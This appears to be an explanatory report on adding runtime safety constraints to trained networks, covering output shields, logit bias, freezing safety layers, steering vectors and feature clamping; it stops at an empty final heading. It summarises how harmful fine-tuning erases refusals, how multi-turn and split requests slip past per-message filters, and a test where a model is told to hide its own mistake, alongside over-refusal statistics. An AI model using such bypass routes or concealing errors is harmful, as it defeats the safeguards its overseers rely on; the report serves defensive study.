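# Inference-Time Constraints and Rule Layers Added to Trained Neural Networks for Safety

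## Trained networks, frozen parameters and added constraints

An inference-time constraint is something engineers add to a trained neural network to change or block what it does when it runs, without retraining it. Examples include a filter that stops requests for bomb recipes before they reach a chatbot, and a short program that overrides a drone's neural controller when the controller issues a dangerous command. The added part is the constraint layer, and the trained network is the base model.

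The usual alternative to adding constraints is more training, which *SafeRI* (2026), a paper on safeguards for models that handle both images and text, describes as changing the deployed model globally. Training also takes data, specialised chips and time. *A Systematic Study of Training-Free Methods for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (Si, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists the practical advantages of avoiding it: an operator can install or withdraw a constraint quickly, log each version, and respond to a new attack without waiting for a new model. *Synthesizing Efficient and Permissive Programmatic Runtime Shields for Neural Policies* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2024) points out that an added constraint is often the only remedy available for a network bought from another company, because the buyer cannot access its internals. The approach assumes that people can keep what a model has learned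 separate from the rules about what it may do, and how far that assumption holds is an open question.

### How a network turns input into output

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, describes layers of simple processing units, loosely inspired by neurons, joined by connections of varying strength. Those strengths are the parameters, or weights. During training, the network produces an answer to an example, an algorithm measures the error and adjusts the weights to reduce it, and the cycle repeats over a very large body of data. Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained network on new examples. Inference is running the network on an input to get an output, without changing the parameters.

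Activations are the intermediate numbers that each layer computes and passes to the next. They change with the input, while parameters stay the same between requests. In an image network, activations in the early layers may represent edges and simple shapes, and activations in deeper layers may represent faces.

A language model is a network whose output is a list of scores, one for every token in its vocabulary, a token being a word or a piece of a word. Engineers call these scores logits. A formula named softmax turns them into probabilities: the probability of token i is exp(z_i) divided by the sum of exp(z_j) over all tokens j, where z stands for the logits. Software then picks a token, either the likeliest one or one drawn at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the network again on the longer text. The probability of a whole answer y to an input x is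 therefore a product of single steps:

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

MMLU, a widely used test, is scored directly from these probabilities. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) introduced it in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, with multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law. Each prompt ends with the word "Answer", and the model's choice is whichever of the tokens A, B, C and D has the highest probability. Random guessing scores about 25%.

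Every token a model generates becomes part of the input for the next one, so an early mistake can spoil everything after it. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, saw this with GSM8K, their set of 8,500 grade-school word problems that take two to eight steps each. (Later models that reason at length before answering do go back over their work, though still token by token.) They sampled 100 solutions to each problem and had a second trained network, a verifier, choose the best. This improved accuracy about as much as making the model thirty times larger. Beyond 400 candidates, however, accuracy began to fall. They attributed this to the search finding wrong solutions that the verifier wrongly rated highly, which is a risk with any checker that is itself a trained network.

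### The constrained system as a formula

Let f be the trained network and x its input. The simplest way to write the constrained system S is

S(x) = C(x, f(x)).

Training has already fixed the parameters of the network f, so the designer chooses only the added constraint C. In *Self-Correcting Neural Networks For Safe Classification*, Leino, Fromherz and colleagues (2021) implemented C as a layer appended to a trained classifier. The layer checks the classifier's input and output against a specification, which states exactly what counts as safe, and returns either the same output or a corrected one. C needs the input x as well as the output f(x) because whether an output is safe usually depends on the circumstances. For example, a command to turn left is unsafe when something is coming from the left.

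C can be as small as a few lines of code. For a quadcopter with tilt angle η and rate of rotation ω, one of the programs that Shi and colleagues generated computes a safe command κ = −0.48η − 1.29ω. If the network's command differs from κ by more than 0.59, the program sends κ to the motors; otherwise it sends the network's command. The program does not refer to the network's parameters. C can also be large, for example when it contains a guard model, a separate trained classifier that screens requests or answers.

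The formula is too simple in several ways. Some constraints rewrite the input before the network runs, so that S(x) = f(g(x)), where g does the rewriting. Others act inside f. If f₁ stands for the earlier layers and f₂ for the later ones, a method that adds a steering vector v to the activations computes

S(x) = f₂(f₁(x) + αv),

where α sets the strength of the push. Here the unmodified output f(x) never comes into existence, so there is nothing for an outer C to inspect or preserve. And when C acts on each token as a language model writes, its choice at one step goes back into f at the next, and the two run in a loop. The quadcopter has a similar loop through the physical world, since a corrected command changes the state the network sees a moment later. In all these cases the parameters of f are untouched, but it is harder to say where the model stops and the constraint starts.

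### Where a constraint can act

Si and colleagues reviewed 27 papers and sorted methods for language models by whether they act on the input, the internals or the output. Their output group includes both choosing tokens and rewriting finished drafts, which are different enough to treat separately. This report splits that group in two and adds the conversation as a whole, which gives five places where a method can act.

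An operator can constrain the input by adding a safety instruction to the system prompt (standing text that precedes the user's message) or by refusing a request outright. Both require only the ability to send text to the model. A constraint on the activations adds or removes a direction while the network is computing, which requires read and write access to the model's internal state. A constraint on the next-token distribution raises, lowers or deletes the probabilities of particular tokens before the software picks one. A constraint on a finished output or action applies after the network is done, when a filter reads the complete answer or a shield replaces a controller's command. A forerunner of the shield is the Simplex architecture in control engineering, in which a simple trusted controller takes over from a complex one.

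Finally, constraints can apply to a whole conversation or sequence of actions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that users can still sometimes get harmful material by breaking a request into smaller steps. Each step may pass a filter that checks one message at a time.

A constraint can monitor a network at one point and act at another. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) lists input prompts, internal computations and outputs among the things developers can monitor. For example, a system may block a finished answer based on the output of a probe, a small classifier that reads activations.

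### What freezing means, and what it leaves alone

Researchers use "freezing" for three different practices. In the simplest, an operator leaves a deployed model unchanged and adds all safety measures outside it. In adapter training, engineers keep the whole base model fixed and train only a small set of added parameters. *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a related design, SafeDecoding, which compares the token probabilities of a frozen model with those of a small "safety expert" and amplifies the safe tokens.

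The remaining sense is nearly the opposite. Someone fine-tunes a model for a new job and freezes only the parameters that seem to carry its safe behaviour. According to *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* (2025), this maintains baseline safety but limits how well the model can adapt. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) reports that refusals do not always survive it, which may be because a frozen layer still exchanges activations with layers that have changed.

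A method that involves no training can still change a network's parameters rather than leave them frozen. Si and colleagues describe ProFS, which identifies directions in a model's activations associated with toxic text, then uses a formula to remove them from some of the model's weight matrices.

A network with frozen parameters assigns the same probabilities to the same input every time, so it remains as likely to answer a dangerous question as before unless something is added to it. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) shows the effect of such additions using 250 safe prompts that sound unsafe, such as a question about where to buy a can of coke, and 200 unsafe prompts for contrast. A 7-billion-parameter Mistral model fully refused 0.8% of the safe prompts. With a safety instruction in its system prompt and its weights unchanged, it fully refused 9.6% of them and complied with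 fewer of the unsafe prompts. When the researchers removed the original system prompt from Meta's Llama 2, full refusals of safe prompts fell from 38% to 14%, and the remaining refusals came from the weights.

### Hard and soft constraints

A hard constraint is a condition that every output is guaranteed to meet, given stated assumptions. Leino and colleagues give an example from a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The network scores five advisories, the first of which is "clear of conflict", meaning that no manoeuvre is necessary. One rule requires that when the other aircraft is distant and much slower, "clear of conflict" must not have the lowest score. If the network outputs 100, 900, 300, 140 and 500 in that situation, it breaks the rule. The added layer reorders the scores to 300, 900, 140, 100 and 500, so "clear of conflict" is no longer lowest and the second advisory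 still has the highest score. The layer provably enforces the rules for every input on which they are compatible with one another, and abstains where they are not. The proof does not cover faulty sensors or rules that do not match their writers' intent.

A soft constraint makes unwanted outputs rarer without ruling them out. OpenAI's developer documentation describes a setting that adds a number between −100 and 100 to the logit of a chosen token before sampling. By the softmax formula, a bias of −1 multiplies the token's odds by about 0.37, so a token that had a 50% chance of being sampled drops to about 27%.

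At −100 the same setting effectively bans a token, but people usually care about meaning. In an example from OpenAI's help page, a model barred from using "pot" in a sentence about making soup may write "saucepan" instead. A suppressed word can also return with different capitals or spelled out in smaller pieces. A constraint can therefore be practically hard for one specification (this token never appears) and quite soft for the one that matters (this subject never comes up), so any claim of a guarantee should state which specification it covers.

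### What constraints cost

Missed harm is harmful output that gets past a constraint layer. Over-refusal is refusing or blocking harmless requests. The equivalent for a controller is overriding a safe command, and Shi and colleagues call a shield permissive if it seldom does so. Capability loss is the drop in performance on ordinary tasks, which for a classifier means lower accuracy. Delay and computation are the extra time, memory and processing needed at each run. Upkeep is the work of keeping the constraint layer suited to its model and rules as both change.

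Models that miss fewer harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones, which is called over-refusal. For *OR-Bench*, Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) had a language model rewrite harmful requests into harmless ones that sound similar. This produced 80,000 safe prompts, about 1,000 of them especially hard, and they added 600 toxic prompts as a check. Across 32 models, the rank correlation between rejecting toxic prompts and refusing safe ones was 0.89. This is a comparison between models, not an experiment on any one of them, but it makes a low rate of missed harm hard to interpret without the over-refusal rate.

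Si and colleagues measured most of these costs together. They gave one safety prompt, originally written for Llama 2, to several small open-weight models.

| Model | Harmful requests refused | Safe XSTest prompts refused | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 67.5% → 90% | 9% → 23% | 55.6% → 52.1% |
| Llama 2 7B | 98.5% → 100% | 40% → 91% | 23.7% → 22.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 90.5% → 97.5% | 5% → 10% | 45.4% → 28.4% |

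The same few sentences of prompt text had very different effects across models. On Mistral 7B, the safety benefit seems to justify the drawbacks, but on Llama 2 7B the text barely improved safety and made the model refuse nine in ten safe prompts. The MMLU scores are somewhat suspect because Llama 2 7B scored below chance even without the added prompt. This suggests that the test format failed to draw out what the models knew, which may also explain part of Llama 3.1's large drop.

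Computation varied just as widely. On Llama 2 7B, the safety prompt more than doubled the average input length, but answers still took about 8.5 seconds. They took 19.3 seconds with ROSE, which also scores each token under a prompt designed to bring out bad behaviour and penalises the tokens that prompt favours. As for upkeep, an activation-editing method meant to reduce bias did so on Mistral 7B and Llama 2 7B. With the same settings on Llama 3.1 8B, it increased bias, and refusals of harmful requests fell from 90.5% to 7%.

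Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated when its scores no longer reliably distinguish the best models, and found high or very high saturation in 29 of the 60 they examined. According to *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026), several frontier models score above 90% on MMLU, and developers have begun to leave it out of their reports. Researchers widely consider GSM8K saturated too, although *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) found that some errors people had blamed on faulty answer keys were real model failures. Cui and colleagues had already judged XSTest too easy for strong models in 2024.

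This matters less for constraint layers than for ranking models against each other, because the useful comparison is between the same model with and without the constraint. A fall from 92% to 80% on MMLU would still be obvious. An unchanged score is weaker evidence that a constraint is harmless, since it could leave grade-school arithmetic intact and still hurt performance on the long, difficult tasks people now use the best models for.

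## Freezing the parts that matter for safety

Companies often fine-tune a safety-trained model for a narrower job, such as answering medical questions or writing code. This can make it less likely to refuse harmful requests, even when the new data are harmless. In *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering*, Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers to 3.5% of the requests in a standard test. Fine-tuning it on 1,000 random examples from Alpaca, a widely used set of ordinary instructions and answers, raised that rate to 18.5%.

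Freezing the parameters that seem to carry the safe behaviour is an attempt to prevent this. The freeze acts only during training, so it adds no delay when the finished model runs. The argument for it has three premises:

1. The model computes its refusals in an identifiable place.
2. Fixing the parameters in that place fixes the behaviour.
3. The remaining parameters are enough to learn the new task.

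There is good evidence that refusal depends heavily on particular parts of a network. It is much less certain that freezing those parts during fine-tuning preserves refusal, and whether it does depends mostly on what the fine-tuning data contain.

### Finding safety layers and neurons

*Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2025) presents the most direct version of the idea. It identifies a short run of consecutive layers in the middle of a model that is crucial for telling malicious questions from normal ones. Baek explains the search in seminar slides of the same title. The researchers gave a model pairs of prompts, either two harmless ones or one harmless and one malicious, and measured how similar its activations were for the two prompts at each layer. In the middle layers, a clear gap in similarity appeared between the two kinds of pair. Versions of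 the models from before safety training did not show this gap, which suggests that safety training produced it.

The researchers used over-refusal to find where the run of layers begins and ends. They multiplied the parameters in a range of layers by a constant slightly above one and counted how many harmless but alarming-sounding prompts, such as "How to kill the process?", the model then refused. Adding another safety layer to the range increased refusals, while adding an unrelated layer weakened the effect. They identified layers 6 to 12 in Llama 3 8B, 6 to 14 in Llama 2 7B and 11 to 15 in Phi-3 mini.

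Other methods also identify layers in the middle of the network, but not exactly the same ones. *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* scaled one layer at a time by 10% or 20% and found layer 13 of Llama 3 8B the most sensitive, just outside the range above (it tested no layer before the eleventh). In *Localizing Safety Alignment*, Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026) copied weights from safety-trained models into matching models without that training, to see which weights transferred refusal. In all six combinations of two model pairs and three sets of harmful prompts, the most effective block of four layers was 8 to 11. Most of the effect came from the feed-forward weights, which process each token separately. The attention weights, which bring in information from other tokens, contributed much less.

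Researchers can also search for individual weights that matter for safety. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, scored every weight in Llama 2 7B by how much the model's tendency to refuse would change if that weight were zero. They estimated this from the gradient, which training uses to decide which way to adjust each weight. They then computed the same score for ordinary instructions and selected the weights that mattered for refusals but not for general ability, about 3% of the total. Without these weights, the model complied with nearly all harmful requests, while its average accuracy on ordinary tests, originally 58%, stayed above 50%.

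The subtraction was essential. When Wei and colleagues removed the weights with the highest safety scores without first excluding those that also served general ability, accuracy fell to about 35%. Many of the weights that refusal relies on evidently also support other abilities, which makes it hard to freeze everything that matters for safety and still teach the model something new.

Li and Kim (2024), in *Superficial Safety Alignment Hypothesis*, sorted whole neurons, each of which involves many weights, into four groups by whether they serve only safety, only general ability, both, or neither. The safety-only group made up 1.4% of Llama 3 8B. Removing it raised compliance with harmful requests from 15.5% to 86.5% and lowered average accuracy on ordinary tests from 61.2% to 57.6%. They interpret safety training as teaching the model a simple choice between fulfilling and refusing a request,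 which would explain why so few components are enough to make it.

### Blocking the updates

Li, Yao and colleagues call their method safely partial-parameter fine-tuning, or SPPFT. In ordinary fine-tuning, each step changes a parameter w according to

w ← w − η × ∂L/∂w,

where L is the error on the new examples, ∂L/∂w is the gradient and η sets the size of the step. SPPFT adds a switch m to the rule:

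w ← w − η × m × ∂L/∂w.

The switch is 0 for every parameter in the safety layers and 1 for all others. Li, Yao and colleagues report that freezing these layers largely preserved safety, kept task performance about the same as with full fine-tuning, and needed less computation. Baek points out that they tested few models, used a dataset of only 721 items, and did not try strong and varied jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's refusals).

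In an earlier, less encouraging experiment, Wei and colleagues froze the weights they had ranked highest for safety in Llama 2 7B and fine-tuned the rest on Alpaca. After fine-tuning on ten examples with nothing frozen, the model complied with 53% of harmful requests. Freezing about two thirds of the neurons (their term, although they scored individual weights) reduced this to 23%. With fifty examples, the same freeze only reduced compliance from 91% to 85%. They concluded that freezing worked only with ten examples and more than half the neurons frozen, and suggested that fine-tuning may create new pathways that bypass the original safety mechanism.

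Li and Kim came to the opposite conclusion, reporting that freezing 7.5% of a model's components preserved its safety while it adapted to new tasks. They attribute this to working with whole neurons, which they consider the natural unit of safety in a language model. The choice of unit may well explain part of the disagreement.

A more recent proposal changes the coordinates in which engineers freeze. Kim, Won and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization*, argue that safety-relevant information is spread across so many individual weights that freezing some of them leaves the rest exposed. Their method, WSR-Tune, first rewrites each weight matrix W as

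W̃ = WU,

where the columns of U are the main directions in which a layer's inputs vary when the model processes harmful requests and refusals. Rotating a map can make a diagonal road run straight up the page, so that one number describes a position along it and not two. In a similar way, the rewriting gathers what matters for safety into fewer numbers. The method freezes the most important tenth of these and trains the others.

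Kim and colleagues fine-tuned a safety-tuned Llama 2 7B on an ordinary task, then tested it with direct harmful requests and three kinds of jailbreak. With nothing frozen, 54% of the attempts succeeded. Freezing 10% of the weights in their usual coordinates reduced the success rate to 34%, and freezing 50% reduced it to 18%. WSR-Tune reduced it to 15% with 10% frozen.

Which parts are frozen seems to matter a great deal. In the same work, SN-Tune, an existing method that freezes safety neurons, left all six models tested more vulnerable than unrestricted fine-tuning did. On Llama 3.1 8B, attacks succeeded on average 54% of the time with SN-Tune and 9% with unrestricted fine-tuning. Kim and colleagues chose a separate learning rate for each method, so the freezing may not account for the whole gap.

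### A hundred harmful examples

Alpaca and mathematics problems contain nothing intended to weaken a model's refusals. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, from October 2026, reports a harder test, in which someone who knows which layers are frozen fine-tunes the model on harmful examples. The researchers used six safety-trained models of 7 to 14 billion parameters: Llama 3.1 8B, Tulu 3 8B (derived from Llama), two sizes of OLMo 2, Qwen2.5 14B and Yi 1.5 9B.

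They first measured how deep the damage was in each network. They ran the original model and a damaged copy on the same text and replaced the copy's activations at one layer with the original's. This had almost no effect at shallow layers, but at a certain depth refusal returned abruptly. On Llama, the refusal rate was at most 5% when they replaced the activations at layer 12, and between 77% and 91% when they did so at layer 15.

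The researchers then froze every layer up to the measured depth and repeated the harmful fine-tuning on a fresh copy. They froze 18 of 32 layers on Llama and 40 of 48 on Yi. Because freezing this many layers might protect a model simply by leaving less of it to train, they also ran a control that froze the same number of layers at the other end of the network. They ran each condition three times.

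After fine-tuning on a hundred harmful examples, none of the six models refused more than 4% of harmful requests, compared with 91% to 100% before. Llama refused 0% to 1%, and freezing made no visible difference. The control freeze did about as badly. When the researchers used SPPFT's own procedure on the layers that Li, Yao and colleagues had published for four models, the models ended up refusing between 0% and 19% of harmful requests. For each model, the researchers could not distinguish the effect of freezing the published layers from that of freezing an equally wide band elsewhere.

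This does not directly contradict the published SPPFT results, because the data were different. According to *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, the original evaluation used ordinary instructions and backdoor data (examples that train a model to misbehave when it sees a hidden trigger). Baek also lists a test with harmful data, so the two accounts of that evaluation do not quite match.

The freeze preserved slightly more caution than refusal rates alone suggest, though far less than the models originally had. The researchers counted an answer as a refusal only if it contained a phrase such as "I cannot". They also used Llama Guard, a guard model, to judge whether each answer was unsafe, and by this measure the freeze reduced harm on all six models. On the larger OLMo, unsafe answers fell from around 90% to between 23% and 63%, although on Llama they remained near 90%. Across the six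 models, the share of answers that were safe but contained no refusal phrase rose from 7% to 30%. For example, when asked to teach people to harass others online, the frozen Llama replied that it is best to be respectful and kind.

### Why locating a behaviour does not protect it

The side-by-side comparison showed that a damaged Llama refuses again if it receives the original activations at layer 15, even though its later layers still contain the changes from fine-tuning. Refusal can therefore be restored from that depth. But the information that leads to a refusal still has to pass through every later layer before it becomes text, and a change in those layers can stop it. Freezing only the layers around layer 15 would not prevent such a change.

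Fine-tuning also reduces the error by adjusting whichever parameters are unfrozen, and a frozen layer does not limit what later unfrozen layers can do with its activations. The measurements on Llama fit this explanation. With layers 0 to 17 frozen, the depth at which the original activations restored refusal moved from layer 15 to layer 27 or 28. With only the first six layers frozen, it stayed at layer 15. The damage moved only when the freeze covered the layers that fine-tuning would otherwise have changed.

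SPPFT may also protect the wrong step. Li, Yao and colleagues chose which layers to freeze based on their role in distinguishing malicious from normal prompts. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* found that this ability largely survives harmful fine-tuning. A probe trained on the original model's activations and applied unchanged to the damaged models scored a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one between 75% and 99.5% of the time. Models without safety training separated the prompts almost as well as their safety-trained counterparts. (The earlier finding that such models show no gap was based on the overall similarity of activations, and a probe can detect much subtler differences.) If harmful fine-tuning mainly breaks the step from recognising a harmful request to refusing it, freezing the layers that recognise the request would not help much.

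A layer's contribution also seems to depend on the layers around it, whether or not that layer is frozen. In five of the six searches by Zong and colleagues, copying in more safety-trained blocks sometimes reduced refusal.

The researchers also tried freezing nearly everything, leaving only the last one or two layers trainable. Llama, Tulu, Qwen and Yi still ended up refusing 13% or less of harmful requests, although hardly any of Qwen's answers were then harmful. The approach worked better on the two OLMo models. With only the last layer trainable, the smaller one refused 66% to 73% of harmful requests and the larger one 90% to 96%. A customer probably could not teach a model much through a single layer, but the experiment did not measure this.

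*Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* cites a similar, earlier result from research on factual knowledge. Hase and colleagues showed in 2023 that the layer where a tracing method locates a fact is not the best layer for editing it.

### Accidental contamination and lost adaptability

Freezing did work when the model was fine-tuned on only a few harmful examples. After five examples, Llama with its first 18 layers frozen still refused 91% to 96% of harmful requests, as it had before fine-tuning. Without freezing, it refused 5% or less. The protection held at ten examples but had collapsed by twenty-five.

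A company that fine-tunes models for customers is more likely to receive a useful dataset with some harmful material mixed in. The researchers simulated this on Llama with sets of 100 examples.

| Harmful examples in 100 | Refusal, nothing frozen | Refusal, first 18 layers frozen | Refusal, last 18 layers frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0–10% | 74–92% | 2–6% |
| 15 | 0–2% | 8–14% | 0–2% |
| 35 | 0–2% | 0–4% | 0–2% |

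The top row is the best evidence for freezing. The effect is large, and the last column shows that it depends on which layers the researchers froze, not just how many. Unsafe answers also fell, from 78–94% to 8–16%. Most of the benefit was gone when 15% of the data was harmful, so freezing offers little protection against anyone who can choose that proportion.

These percentages may be misleading for larger datasets. The freeze held and failed at roughly the same number of harmful examples whether or not they were mixed with ordinary data. If the number matters more than the proportion, a customer with 10,000 examples, 5% of them harmful, would be far beyond the safe range, because that is 500 harmful examples rather than the five in a dataset of 100. The experiment used only one size of dataset, so it cannot show whether the number or the proportion matters more.

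The number of harmful examples the freeze can withstand also varies by model. With twenty-five harmful examples, the smaller OLMo kept almost all of its refusals under the freeze, while Tulu and Qwen kept only part of theirs. On Yi, the control freeze protected refusal nearly as well, so the choice of layers seems to have mattered little. The larger OLMo resisted small numbers of harmful examples without any freeze, so the benefit of freezing could not be tested there.

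This protection makes the model less adaptable, since fewer trainable parameters leave it less room to learn, but the loss was modest in the mixed-data experiment. The researchers measured how low a probability the model assigned to correct answers on the new task, so lower scores are better. The score was 1.94 before fine-tuning, 1.44 to 1.53 after unrestricted fine-tuning, and 1.52 to 1.56 with the first 18 layers frozen, so the frozen model kept most of the improvement. Freezing the last 18 layers gave a score of 1.35 to 1.37, which is better than freezing nothing, so the small loss came from the position of the frozen layers rather than their number. The early and middle layers seem to be useful both for refusing and for learning new tasks.

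Kim and colleagues found a similarly small loss of accuracy on GSM8K, the school mathematics problems. After fine-tuning with nothing frozen, Llama 2 7B's chat version solved 41.2% of the problems, and attacks on it succeeded 20.8% of the time. Freezing the weights most important for safety reduced these figures to 40.4% and 9.2%, and WSR-Tune reduced them to 39.0% and 6.9%. Losing one or two points of accuracy seems worthwhile to cut successful attacks by more than half. Stronger restrictions can reduce accuracy much more. AsFT, which penalises updates that depart from a safety-related direction, reduced successful attacks to 5.3% but also reduced accuracy to 19.7%. All these tasks are fairly close to what the models could already do, and freezing weights might harm performance more on tasks that need substantially new knowledge or skills.

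Freezing therefore seems worthwhile for a company that runs the fine-tuning itself and expects an occasional bad example. It requires few resources, needs no extra component when the model runs, and reduces accuracy only slightly on ordinary data. It does not protect a model whose weights anyone can download, because whoever downloads the weights decides which of them to freeze.

Even in the favourable case, the company would need to know how many harmful examples its model can tolerate and keep the data below that number. *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* helps remove harmful examples by using the layer most sensitive to safety. It compares each training example's activations at that layer with those of known refusals and known harmful answers, and removes the examples closest to the harmful ones. This reduces the damage from fine-tuning without freezing anything, and it can catch harmless-looking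 examples that a content filter would miss. Engineers can also apply a safety patch after fine-tuning or retrain only the safety neurons, and they could combine either method with a freeze.

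## Steering vectors and adapters inside a frozen network

Engineers can also keep all of the base model's parameters frozen and add a soft constraint inside it that acts each time the model runs. This may be a direction that pushes activations toward refusal, a rule that pushes them only when they have drifted, or a small set of trained parameters.

### A direction from two averages

The simplest steering vector is a difference in means. An engineer runs the model on harmful prompts that it refuses and harmless prompts that it answers, records the activations at one layer, and averages each set. The steering vector is

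v = μ_harmful − μ_harmless,

and at inference the software adds a multiple of it to the activations h at that layer:

h ← h + αv.

Later layers then receive activations more like those that normally lead to a refusal.

Suppose activations had only two numbers and later layers produced a refusal whenever the first was above 3. Two harmful prompts give (3.5, 2) and (4.5, 4), with mean (4, 3). Two harmless prompts give (0, 1) and (2, 3), with mean (1, 2). The steering vector is the difference between the means, (3, 1), and a strength of α = 0.5 adds (1.5, 0.5) to every prompt's activations. A jailbreak at (2, 2), which the model previously answered, moves to (3.5, 2.5) and is now refused. The harmless prompt at (0, 1) moves to (1.5, 1.5) and still gets an answer, but the one at (2, 3) moves to (3.5, 3.5), and the model wrongly refuses it. The second number also rises by 0.5 for every prompt,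 although it has no effect on refusal. If later layers use it for arithmetic, the model may get worse at arithmetic.

Real activations have thousands of numbers, and the engineer has to choose where to measure them. In *Constitutional Adapters*, Lowet and Kurzeja (2026) computed a refusal vector for Qwen3.5-4B from 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts. They measured the difference in activations between the two sets at 32 layers and nine token positions, which gave 288 candidate vectors. They discarded those that changed answers to harmless prompts too much or failed other checks, and chose one of the remaining 23. They also had to choose the vector's strength, α, and settled on 0.3 after trying three values. Adding the vector lowered the success rates of four ready-made jailbreaks by 19 to 34 percentage points, from between 24% and 56%. It also raised refusals of safe XSTest prompts by 10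 points, from 5%.

### Clamping a single feature

A difference in means can mix several things together, as the second number in the example shows. A sparse autoencoder is an attempt to separate them. It is a small extra network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

h ≈ c₁f₁ + c₂f₂ + c₃f₃ + …

Nearly all the coefficients c are zero for any given token. Each direction f is called a feature, and ideally it corresponds to one recognisable concept or behaviour. To clamp feature j, the software sets its coefficient to a fixed value k. If it also adds back whatever part of h the autoencoder failed to reproduce, the result is

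h ← h + (k − c_j)f_j.

Clamping is therefore steering along a feature, with a strength that depends on how active the feature already is.

In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) trained an autoencoder with 24,576 features on the sixth layer of Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model. They asked the model for a manual on making a Molotov cocktail and recorded which features were active while it refused. Fewer than a hundred were active on at least two tokens. They clamped candidate features to a high value, tested them on 250 other prompts, and chose the one that most consistently raised refusals of unsafe prompts.

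They then compared two clamp values with a safety instruction in the system prompt. WildGuard is a set of safe and unsafe prompts that includes disguised requests, and Crescendo is an attack that starts from an innocent topic and escalates over several turns.

| Measure | Nothing added | Safety prompt | Clamp at 10 | Clamp at 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe WildGuard prompts refused | 58.3% | 69.5% | 90.7% | 96.0% |
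| Safe WildGuard prompts refused | 6.0% | 18.1% | 40.6% | 68.4% |
| Crescendo attacks that succeeded | 55.9% | 29.4% | 42.7% | 32.6% |
| MMLU accuracy | 68.8% | 68.0% | 58.6% | 36.0% |
| GSM8K accuracy | 82.5% | 83.5% | 70.0% | 35.6% |

At the higher clamp, the model refused nearly every unsafe prompt, but it also refused two thirds of the safe ones, and its MMLU score was only 11 points above random guessing. O'Brien and colleagues found no case of the model refusing a benchmark question, so over-refusal does not explain the lost accuracy. They suggested that the features behind refusal are more entangled with general abilities than researchers had assumed. This fits Wei and colleagues' earlier finding that many of the weights refusal relies on also support other abilities.

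Clamping one feature at a high value throughout, even in the middle of an arithmetic problem, probably contributed too. The model's answers mostly began to change only at clamp values above 10, so the range between having no effect and doing damage was narrow. The safety prompt also stopped more Crescendo attacks than either clamp, with almost no loss of accuracy.

### Reducing the side effects

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, give a geometric account of the lost accuracy. If steering moves an activation from h to x, they define the collateral damage as the average squared change along all the other feature directions f:

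E[(f · (x − h))²].

In the two-number example, the unwanted rise of 0.5 along the second axis counts as 0.25. Nguyen and colleagues steered Qwen2.5-14B and found a correlation stronger than −0.9 between collateral damage and accuracy across six benchmarks. Some of this correlation is expected, since stronger steering increases the damage by definition and usually lowers accuracy too.

Nobody can list all of a model's features, so Nguyen and colleagues use the activations that ordinary text produces to estimate the damage steering does. The estimate is higher for changes along directions the model uses heavily. Their method, COAST, picks the activation with the least estimated damage among those that have the original length and the desired alignment with the steering direction. At most two activations would meet these conditions if each consisted of only two numbers, but with thousands of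 numbers a great many do, which gives COAST room to avoid directions that matter for other tasks. The method adds between 0.9% and 4% overhead to inference.

Steering less often can also reduce side effects. O'Brien and colleagues credit Lee and colleagues with proposing conditional steering in 2024, after they found that constant steering toward refusal could degrade overall performance. The software first checks whether a prompt meets some condition, such as resembling known harmful requests, and adds the vector only if it does. The model then processes harmless prompts without steering unless the check misclassifies them, so over-refusal depends largely on the check's accuracy.

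Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, make this decision separately for each token. They train a simple classifier on activations from good and bad answers, which yields a direction v of length 1 and a boundary m. A token's position along the direction is ρ = h · v. If ρ is at or above m, the software leaves the token alone. If ρ is below m, one method moves the token to a fixed target s,

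h ← h + (s − ρ)v,

and the other reflects it across the boundary,

h ← h + 2α(m − ρ)v.

For example, let m = 2, s = 4 and α = 1. A token at 0 moves to 4 under either rule. A token at 1.9 moves to 4 under the target rule but only to 2.1 under the mirror rule. A token at 3 stays where it is, whereas uniform steering would move it as far as every other token.

Herbster and colleagues tested these rules on honesty and compassion rather than refusal. In the honesty test, a system prompt told Llama 3.3 70B to hide a mistake from an earlier session, such as missing a security flaw in a code review. The test measured whether steering could restore an honest answer. In single answers, the gated and uniform methods did about equally well, all scoring roughly 62 to 77 out of 100 for honesty, as judged by another language model. Their text remained coherent.

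The methods differed in longer conversations and on unrelated tasks. Over five to ten turns, uniform steering made the model repeat itself heavily, while the gated methods caused much less repetition. Uniform steering also reduced general capabilities the most. The mirror rule preserved them best, and the target rule reduced them only when it steered Llama toward honesty. The same honesty direction also worked on models made dishonest by fine-tuning rather than by a prompt. In a test on models trained to conceal a behaviour, it doubled the rate at which auditors discovered the behaviour.

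These results are good evidence that leaving most tokens alone protects fluency and capability, but weaker evidence about over-refusal, because the boundary could still misclassify a harmless question that resembles a harmful one.

### Activation capping and the Assistant Axis

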